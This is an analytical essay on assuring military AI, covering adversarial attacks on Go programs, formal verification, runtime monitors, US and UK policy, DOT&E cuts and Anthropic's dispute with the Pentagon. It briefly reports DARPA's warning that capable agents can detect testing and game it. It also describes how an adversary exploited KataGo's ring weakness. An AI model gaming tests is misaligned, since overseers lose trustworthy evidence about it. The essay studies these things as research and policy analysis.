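In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the numbers inside it. With less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per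 cent.

The adversary was a poor player, and amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo by luring the program into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that a novice can learn to see. Human experts studied the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs with the same weakness.

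This is very strong experimental evidence that high average skill can hide gross failures. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, in a contest with fixed rules and no hidden information. A commander who had watched it defeat every professional would have had no reason to expect that a weak player could beat it repeatedly. The nearest equivalent in a weapon would be a classifier that outperforms every analyst on real imagery but fails whenever someone parks vehicles in a certain pattern. Every copy would share the weakness, and a rival supplier's product might too.

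A force could deny an enemy the kind of access that Wang and colleagues had, at least until the enemy captured a drone with the network on board. The experts' success also shows that once someone has found a trick, it can work without that access.

Repairs have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three.

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions that exhibit the trick. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent. A new adversary also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.
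- The researchers then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched moderately. Deeper search made the defender harder to beat.
- Finally, they built a program around a different type of network, in case the old type was at fault. The ring trick beat that one too.

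Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People see these variations as nearly the same and can counter them equally easily, but the retrained networks had learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general. If an armed force retrains its classifier after a decoy confuses it, it should therefore commission a new search for attacks, because retesting with the old decoy would give a reassuring but almost worthless result. The discovery may be more useful for instructing crews than for retraining the network, since people can apply the instruction "distrust it near large rings" to every variant.

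The result of a search depends on the searchers' skill and time, so Tseng and colleagues report how much computation each attack took. A buyer can then at least say what level of effort the system withstood. Military testing has not reached this stage. DARPA says in its description of the SABER programme that researchers have tried such attacks mostly under controlled conditions, and that the operational security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. SABER is meant to build a team that attacks military AI systems as an enemy would. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the programme is planned to last about two years.

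Language models further complicate testing. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan written with two civilian agencies, warns that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and "game" the test. It calls for evaluations that suddenly disrupt the agent's surroundings, and for tests that keep changing. Missile crews also behave better when an inspector is present, but commanders know this and allow for it.

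### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a statement about all of a system's inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample. Engineers state the required property mathematically, for instance that a collision-avoidance network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. A program then either proves the property or produces an input that violates it. Such an input is especially valuable because it shows a crew exactly where one failure lies.

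Proving how a neural network will behave is difficult because it can have so many possible states. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network's behaviour is simple once the pattern of units is known. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of networks this size, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Their method rules out most patterns without examining them. Later tools handle much larger image classifiers, but usually prove only weak properties, such as that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter its label. Such a proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as those an enemy could make with paint.

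Yang and colleagues proved a limit in principle for an idealised form of transformers, the type of network behind language models. Even for networks with two layers, no algorithm can work out how long the training examples must be to guarantee correct behaviour on longer inputs. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

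Real computers round numbers more coarsely than this ideal. For transformers that round everywhere, Yang and colleagues found that one can calculate an input length up to which testing is sufficient, but this length can grow exponentially with the size of the model. They describe a one-layer network that answers "yes" only if a certain symbol appears at least 2ᵖ times, where p is the number of bits of precision. With 30 bits, that is more than a billion times. A tester who tried every shorter input would conclude that the network always answers "no". Such worst cases rule out a general method that would certify any model from tests of limited length, though they do not prevent anyone from verifying a particular model on short inputs.

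The other obstacle is defining the property to be proved. Engineers can define "within 500 metres", but nobody has a mathematical definition of "looks like a tank", so they cannot prove that a system identifies tanks correctly. Verifying a model's output is often more practical than verifying the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a toolkit that would let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. A course-of-action generator could likewise pass each plan to a simple, formally verified program that checks fuel, ranges and bridge loads. This check would have caught some of the unworkable plans in the DASH trials, though it could not show whether a plan was wise.

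### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to a moving vehicle. A simple, verified monitor runs alongside a complex controller and overrides it with a backup manoeuvre when the vehicle is about to leave safe limits. Engineers do not need to predict or even understand the controller, because their proof covers only the monitor and the backup manoeuvre.

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. It continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and hands back control. The US Air Force began to install it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn. The method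 works just as well when the unpredictable controller is a learned model instead of a human pilot.

The monitor must act early enough to prevent a crash but late enough not to interfere with the pilot. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If rolling level takes one second and pulling up at five times gravity takes about another 135 metres, the monitor must act by 235 metres above the ground, plus a margin for map errors. If the margin is too generous, the monitor will take control during ordinary low flying, and pilots will switch it off. The designers therefore gave not impeding the pilot a higher priority than preventing collisions.

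This works because the danger is measurable, a safe manoeuvre exists and the monitor needs only a map and a few readings from the jet. Each of these conditions can fail. A monitor can keep an uncrewed jet inside a block of sky or stop a boat that approaches a beach, but it cannot recognise that a track labelled "hostile" is an airliner, because that would take a better classifier than the one that labelled it. Air defence also lacks a safe manoeuvre, since holding fire may let an attack destroy the base. For these decisions, runtime assurance can limit where and how often a weapon fires, but it cannot check that the target is the right one.

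*AI Forge* lists the equivalent for AI agents as an unsolved problem. Checking every action before an agent takes it would cause long delays, so DARPA suggests that only high-stakes actions should wait for approval. That requires a way to recognise high-stakes actions. A launch order is easy to recognise as high-stakes, but it is hard to recognise the stakes of a small error in a summary that a commander will later rely on.

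Interventions are also evidence of where a controller is weak. If a monitor overrides one controller 40 times in a month, 35 of them in crosswinds, the crew can learn, without losing an aircraft, that the controller performs poorly in those conditions. But the crew has to be told about the overrides because, as Bainbridge warned of automation generally, a safeguard that corrects a growing fault without reporting it also hides the fault.

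### Assurance cases

No single method finds every failure, so engineers combine evidence from several in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated place. They start with a main claim, such as that an autonomous boat will collide no more often than a crewed one in a certain bay during the day. They then divide it into narrower claims about detecting other vessels, obeying the collision rules and stopping if the communications link fails, and attach evidence to each. This lets readers see which claims rest on simulation and challenge them.

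Such an argument depends on every one of its parts. If the main claim needs five narrower ones and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 77 per cent if they are independent and could be as low as 75 per cent if they are not. The division may also be incomplete, because nobody thought of a sixth claim that was necessary.

British defence has long experience of using and misusing safety cases. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger but missed it, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. People writing a safety case for a new AI system can't rely on such a record, but they may be under more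 pressure to reach the desired conclusion.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) follows a model through data collection, training, verification and deployment, and sets out what the evidence should show at each stage. Training data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The survey is a good checklist, and it would have prompted someone to ask how many foggy images a classifier had trained on. It does not test whether systems that satisfy the checklist fail less often, or less surprisingly, than others. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, where Rob Ashmore works, also published a short guide in 2021, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*.

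### DARPA's attempt to predict performance

The most direct research on prediction is a US programme, AIQ, which grew out of dissatisfaction with benchmarks. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the programme's call for proposals, set out to test whether mathematics could guarantee what an AI model will and will not do. DARPA says elsewhere that current evaluations give AI systems quizzes like those designed for people, which offer no guarantee about real-world applications.

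AIQ has two 18-month phases. Some teams develop theories that predict a model's performance, and others test the predictions. The work moves from specific problems to classes of problems, and finally to the question of which type of model would suit a given class before anyone trains it. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to build the test software, MAGNET. The software checks the theories against full-scale models and generates deliberately difficult problems outside the usual range.

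For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5 per cent of the test value. That would be a real advance on present practice, but it is coarse for equipment that already works well. If the value is an accuracy score, a forecast of 98 per cent would meet the target even if the system then scored 94 per cent, making three times as many errors as forecast. A force choosing between a crew that errs 2 per cent of the time and software that may err 1 per cent of the time would learn little from such a forecast. Even an accurate forecast of the average would not identify which cases fail.

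Published results are limited so far. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a July 2026 talk, the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, said there was "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports active research, including using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but gives no figures for how accurate any prediction was. *AI Forge*, published in June, still lists evaluation that credibly predicts an agent's performance among the problems for universities to solve.

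### Matching methods to uncertainties

The table sets the methods against the sources of uncertainty that a replacement creates.

| What users are unsure about | Methods that help | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed conditions cause failures | Envelope sampling, simulation | Conditions nobody listed, and rare combinations of three or more |
| Whether the output now on the screen is wrong | Calibrated scores, conformal prediction | How far the scores hold once conditions change |
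| Whether the situation is new to the system | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | New situations that look ordinary to the network, and errors in familiar ones |
| What an enemy could exploit | Adversarial testing | Weaknesses that a more skilled or patient search would find |
| The worst the system could physically do | Formal verification, runtime assurance | Any harm that nobody can define as a measurable limit, such as a wrong identification |
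| How several AI systems will affect each other | Simulation, in part | Most of it, because the other methods usually examine one system at a time |
| What an update has changed | Repeating all of the above | Whatever the force has no time to repeat before the next update |
| How crews will use the outputs and warnings | None of these alone | Everything that only trials of people and software together can show |

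## How armed forces decide that a system is ready

Test results and engineering methods reduce doubt about a system, but a person has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. In the US forces, programme managers judge whether the technology is mature, testers report whether it works, lawyers check that its use would be lawful, and senior officials or commanders approve it. Few of their standard measures cover how well users can predict its failures.

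### Technology readiness levels

The most common measure of maturity is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 7, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real operations. The scale lets officials compare different technologies and spot a programme that depends on an untried invention.

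A system with low readiness is at risk of delay as well as failure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's rapid prototyping and fielding pathway between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies when they joined. It also found that programmes on the pathway were ending without equipment that the forces could field.

According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, the technology readiness scale suits hardware better than AI. Mechanical systems usually fail in repeatable ways, so a successful demonstration in one place is decent evidence of how they will perform in similar places. A learned model can reach level 7 in a demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. Even a flawless demonstration is a short test, so it can rule out little more than high failure rates.

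The scale also does not measure whether the training data resembled the intended theatre of war, or whether the crew know when to doubt the output. A model can become less ready when developers retrain it or an enemy changes its camouflage, whereas officials seldom have reason to move a finished engine back down the scale. Readiness levels are still useful for judging whether an invention works at all, but they were not designed to certify safety, so it is a mistake to treat level 7 or 8 as permission to rely on a system.

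### Five proposed criteria for AI

*Rethinking Technological Readiness* proposes that an AI system should also have to pass five criteria before deployment.

- **Alignment** is how closely the system's behaviour matches its commanders' aims and rules. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, would fail if it searched outside its authorised area.
- **Justified confidence** is evidence from varied tests that the system works, together with an understanding of how it fails.
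- **Governance** covers control of software versions, monitoring after deployment, and a way to shut the system down.
- **Data readiness** is how well the training and test data match the mission. A drone trained only on summer images would score poorly for winter.
- **Human readiness** is whether users have the training and procedures to work with the system and know its limits.

A high score on one criterion does not make up for a low score on another. A force with an urgent need could still deploy a system that only partly met one criterion, but it would have to record the shortfall and plan around it. The criteria would distinguish between the two invented engagement modes, even though both are 98 per cent reliable. Mode A, which errs only on low-flying helicopters, could be approved for use on other aircraft. It would be hard to approve Mode B for any use because nobody understands how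 it fails.

The proposal's main weakness is that it sets no pass marks. According to the proposal, alignment is partly a matter of judgement and assessments of human readiness can be subjective, so two assessors could disagree about the same system. No one has shown that systems with good scores fail less often in service, either. The forecasting test proposed earlier would give assessments of human readiness a firmer basis.

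### Whether people catch the errors

Forces often accept an imperfect system because a person will be watching it. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a session at an international summit in Seoul. It reports that many systems depend on people to fix machine errors, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do. Testers also often neglect cases where a person overrules a correct output.

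Testing AI software without its operators can lead a buyer to choose the system that performs worse in use. In one example, an AI that is 95 per cent reliable does worse in use than one that is 90 per cent reliable, because its operators struggle to correct it. If operators catch one in five of the first system's errors and four in five of the second's, and never overrule a correct output, then 4 per cent of the first system's outputs are still wrong after checking, compared with 2 per cent of the second's.

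Testers can run software on a million cases but may get only a few dozen operators. Suppose 20 operators each face 30 machine errors and catch 80 per cent of them on average. If all operators were equally good, the margin of error on that average, over 600 errors, would be about three percentage points. If their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin is about seven points. Giving each operator 60 errors barely reduces this margin, but doubling the number of operators reduces it to about five points. Testers therefore need more operators, including average crews as well as the best ones.

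Trials also need errors to be as rare as they are in service. At an error rate of 2 per cent, an operator has to check about 1,500 outputs to encounter 30 errors. One solution is to plant known errors in long, ordinary exercises. Many airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. An air-defence unit could plant false labels only in a simulator or with its launchers disconnected, so it would still have to guess how real danger would change the result.

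Helmer and colleagues add that such tests usually come late in development, when changes are hard to make, and that nobody has a validated way to simulate the human members of the team. Boardman, who works at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, expects forces to repeat the tests whenever the setting changes, possibly in the theatre of war. An update can improve the software but make the team perform worse if the crew rely on their knowledge of the old version and check the wrong cases.

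### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. This comes close to requiring predictability. The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators must be able to understand its controls, and training must cover its limitations.

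The directive does not quantify sufficient confidence. It tasks a senior official with overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It also doesn't specify who must have anticipated the weapon's behaviour. An engineer with all the test data may have anticipated behaviour that the crew could not, as happened with the Patriot's misclassified tracks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive lacks specific protocols for testing AI.

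An autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action, generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exemptions include weapons that only engage targets an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that engage equipment rather than people to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to fit the second description, so the kind of automation with the best-documented record of friendly fire can avoid the senior review. A reason for this exemption is that people cannot approve every shot in a missile raid. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests.

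Deciding which weapons are exempt can be difficult. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a person selected. The article also describes drones that can complete an attack alone but by policy wait for an operator's approval. A change of procedure could therefore mean that an exempt weapon needs review, even if its software stays the same.

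The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon, so it would not apply to an unarmed autonomous boat or, in most cases, a course-of-action generator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. That definition would bring some targeting software under the directive even before it is connected to a weapon.

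Testers must check that each software change has not weakened critical safety features. The system needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. Testers must also show that developers can quickly reprogram the system to correct unwanted behaviour.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent cases. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last.

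In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Congress's auditors reported in October that AI weapons projects do not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects they surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

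Congress may add its own rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require ways for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how a weapon selects targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a record, Patriot crews in 2003 might have known about the radar locks that pilots had noticed.

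### British policy and legal review

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, including software unrelated to weapons, such as planning tools. It requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the people responsible for them to understand the systems and their outputs well enough for their role. Senior officers are answerable for how each part of the ministry uses AI. The British directive puts more weight on whether people understand a system, while the American one puts more on whether a weapon behaves as anticipated. Neither specifies how often a system must behave as its users expect.

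Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges member states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, but the US directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

The law of war forbids a commander to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, and the commander can't make that comparison without some idea of what the weapon will hit. A legal reviewer could recommend mode A on condition that crews identify low-flying helicopters themselves. The reviewer would have only an average error rate for mode B, and the law does not specify which rates are acceptable. Retraining can also change the behaviour that the reviewer assessed. The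 American directive requires legal review of modifications, but someone still has to decide which of a learned system's frequent updates are large enough to count as modifications.

### The policy of speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a target of giving staff the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

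Thirty days can be enough to measure a tool's error rate. Ten officers who each assessed 20 plans a day for 20 working days would assess 4,000 plans. If all the plans were sound, the error rate on similar problems would probably be below 0.1 per cent. But a month may be too short to show whether staffs still notice rare mistakes once they are used to the tool.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers and buy models from several suppliers. It also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and commissions standard testing methods. It defines all four qualities but does not mention predictability. It defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions. A system could meet that definition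 even if its users had no idea which conditions would make it fail.

Under one clause, no supplier may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to materially modify, disable or block the use of an AI system that the forces depend on for their missions. This should make systems more predictable, because a staff would at least know when its model had changed. The preference for several suppliers protects against a shared fault or a commercial dispute, but users must then learn the weaknesses of several models.

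### A smaller test office

As the Pentagon sped up adoption, it shrank DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons deployment, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

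Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to a breakdown in GAO's June audit. The same breakdown lists only 89 posts before the cuts, perhaps because it counts them differently. The land warfare team had shrunk from 19 posts to five and the naval team from 15 to eight, while the cyber team had lost only one of its ten. DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the smaller staff does not explain the whole fall.

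The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know, and that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Staff have reason to defend their own office, but they are also the people who know which tests they have stopped examining. GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops (Military Times, 2026). One year is too short to expect many such cases, and an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults even if more exist.

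The largest gap in oversight is in rapid programmes. In February 2026, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on the rapid pathway, and its staff feared that the services would use the pathway to avoid legally required tests. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies that adapt.

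### The costs of delay and of error

When Hegseth announced a wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has force because troops waiting for a better system have to fight with a worse one in the meantime, and GAO found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Under Directive 3000.09, minimising failures likewise does not mean never engaging a target.

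In a hypothetical example, human crews let through ten attacking drones a month. Officials think new software has an 80 per cent chance of letting through five and a 20 per cent chance of letting through 20. The table shows the average result over two years.

| Choice | Drones that get through in 24 months |
|---|---|
| Keep the crews | 240 |
| Field the software at once and never check it | 192 |
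| Keep the crews for six months of testing, then choose the better option | 168 |
| Field the software at once, and go back to the crews if a fault appears within two months | 148 |

Fielding the software without any check is better than keeping the crews. It is also better than testing first if the software will be in use for less than a year, which favors speed when versions change quickly. Fielding it at once with good monitoring is the best option, but this result depends on any fault appearing in ordinary use within two months. If the software fails only in a mass raid, the force may not discover the fault until it loses the base.

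The averages also depend on crews using what they receive. If operators see an early failure, they may ignore the software or invent a workaround, as the captain of the destroyer John S. McCain did. The restrictions on Patriot fire after the 2003 shootdowns show that a force can lose much of the speed it bought a system for if it fields the system before its users understand it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness* warns that leaders will not adopt AI that is routinely unreliable.

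Cutting operational testing may also save less time than it appears to. GAO blames slow delivery largely on immature technology and on development in long, fixed steps. If GAO is right, reducing the test office would leave the main causes of delay in place and pass some undiscovered faults on to operators. That would turn acquisition risk into operational risk, the reverse of what Hegseth intended. Speed is easier to justify for tools whose mistakes are visible and reversible, such as software that drafts a supply plan, than for weapons whose worst fault might appear only once.

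### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, whose model Claude was in use on the Pentagon's secret networks, argued that its own product was not ready for fully autonomous weapons. It wanted its contract to keep a ban on that use and on mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability.

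The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its officials objected to a private company deciding which lawful missions the armed forces could carry out. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The June memorandum calls for ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this provision as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

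Language models behave inconsistently in repeated tests, which makes Amodei's technical claim plausible, since a weapon that behaved differently each time would be hard to supervise. A company also has little commercial reason to say that its product is unfit for a customer's purpose, although Anthropic does gain from a reputation for caution. But neither side published failure rates for Claude in selecting targets, or for the crews or software it might have replaced, so there was no public standard for judging what was "not reliable enough". The claim also does not apply to every autonomous weapon, because an anti-radar drone that homes on a signal does not need a language model.

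The Pentagon's concern about control is also about predictability, because a commander cannot plan around a model that its supplier might withdraw or that might refuse a request in the middle of an operation. But the supplier may know about weaknesses that the customer has not had time to find. It can act on that knowledge by limiting the model's use in the contract. It could also share the test results with officials who have security clearances, which would leave the decision with the government.

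In principle, Directive 3000.09 already sets out a process for settling the question. It would require testing and normally two senior reviews for a weapon that used Claude to select targets, but would not ban it. Just Security finds no reports that the United States has authorised an offensive weapon of this kind, though the Pentagon has not directly ruled it out. Anthropic's ban would have mattered in practice only if officials had approved a weapon that the company thought unfit, or waived its review. How likely that was depends on the quality of the testing, which is one reason the cuts to DOT&E matter to both sides.

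### The uncrewed fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program shows how a decision to field a system can consist of several smaller decisions. The program's two designs first flew in the second half of 2025. In April 2026, one aircraft crashed because of an autopilot miscalculation. That aircraft's design returned to flight in May, and in June the Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs. A large exercise followed in the autumn, and a live missile shot by December.

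The Air Force thus committed itself to production before the exercise and the missile shot. Production does not count as fielding under the directive, which defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use. There are also practical reasons to start early, since factories take a long time to start up and the Air Force can load better software into a finished airframe. But each delivery will add to the pressure to accept software that is not quite good enough, because the Air Force will already have paid for aircraft, trained their crews and announced a fleet of 500.

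Each event also gave only limited evidence. The crash and the repair exposed one fault, with an aircraft lost but no one killed. An exercise can show whether pilots and ground crews can work with the jets, but people write its scenarios, and the opponents do not have an enemy's freedom or motives. A missile shot shows that the aircraft, its data links and the weapon work together, but even if the first shot hits, the true success rate could be as low as 5 per cent.

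Pilots most need to know what the jet will do when it loses contact with them or meets something unfamiliar. Running the forecasting test each time the jet loses contact during an exercise would show how well they can predict this. Pilots who predicted correctly 19 times in 20 would have much better grounds for trust than pilots who had only watched a successful missile shot.

The rules depend on the jet's task. If a pilot assigns each target, the jet counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Under the directive, naming a general type of target does not count as selecting a target, so an order to attack any enemy fighter in a block of airspace would make the jet an autonomous weapon. A change to its orders, and perhaps to a software setting, could move the same aircraft from one category to the other.

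### Staged fielding and fallback

A force can extend its trust in a system in stages. It can first run the software beside the existing crew, with only the crew's decisions taking effect. Next it can show the crew the software's advice, then let the software act alone on easy cases, and finally widen the range of conditions in which it may act. Officials should write down beforehand what evidence will justify each step and what will reverse it, because a unit that has grown to like the system may otherwise explain away its failures.

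When a crew and an AI system run in parallel, investigators can compare their total errors by examining only the cases where they disagree. Suppose a crew and a classifier each label 10,000 tracks as hostile or friendly, and disagree on 250. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. If the classifier was right 150 times and the crew 100 times, the classifier made 50 fewer errors overall, because both made the same errors on the other 9,750 tracks. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 500 such trials. The 100 tracks that only the crew got right show what the force would lose by removing the crew. Investigators should still check a sample of the agreed labels for mistakes that both made.

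The results do not fully carry over to the next stage, because once the crew can see the classifier's label, they may follow it on some of those 100 tracks. The force has to measure how well the crew and the classifier perform together, and do so again when the software starts to act alone and the crew only watch.

Starting with a few units limits the damage. In the drone example, suppose that ten batteries share the work equally and the software is the bad version. Over two months, fielding it in all ten would let through 20 more drones than the crews would have, compared with two more if it were fielded in only one. However, if the software is good, starting with one battery means the force forgoes most of the benefit for those two months. A rare fault would also take longer to appear in one battery than in ten.

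A fallback works only if people can still use it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after dropping it in the 1990s, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. Keeping an old air-defence system as a fallback also requires spare parts, working radios, instructors who have run the equipment, and regular practice so that crews don't lose the skill. Two days of manual drill in a month of 20 working days would take a tenth of a crew's time.

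Another option is to keep some units permanently on the old system. If eight batteries use software that lets through 5 per cent of attackers and two use crews that let through 10 per cent, the average rises from 5 to 6 per cent. But a software fault cannot stop all ten batteries, and the force keeps an up-to-date record of crew performance to compare with the next version of the software. Crew-operated batteries do not help against an attack too fast for any crew. In that case, the realistic fallback may be a simpler automatic mode, a second supplier's program, or moving aircraft and people away from the base until engineers have found the fault.
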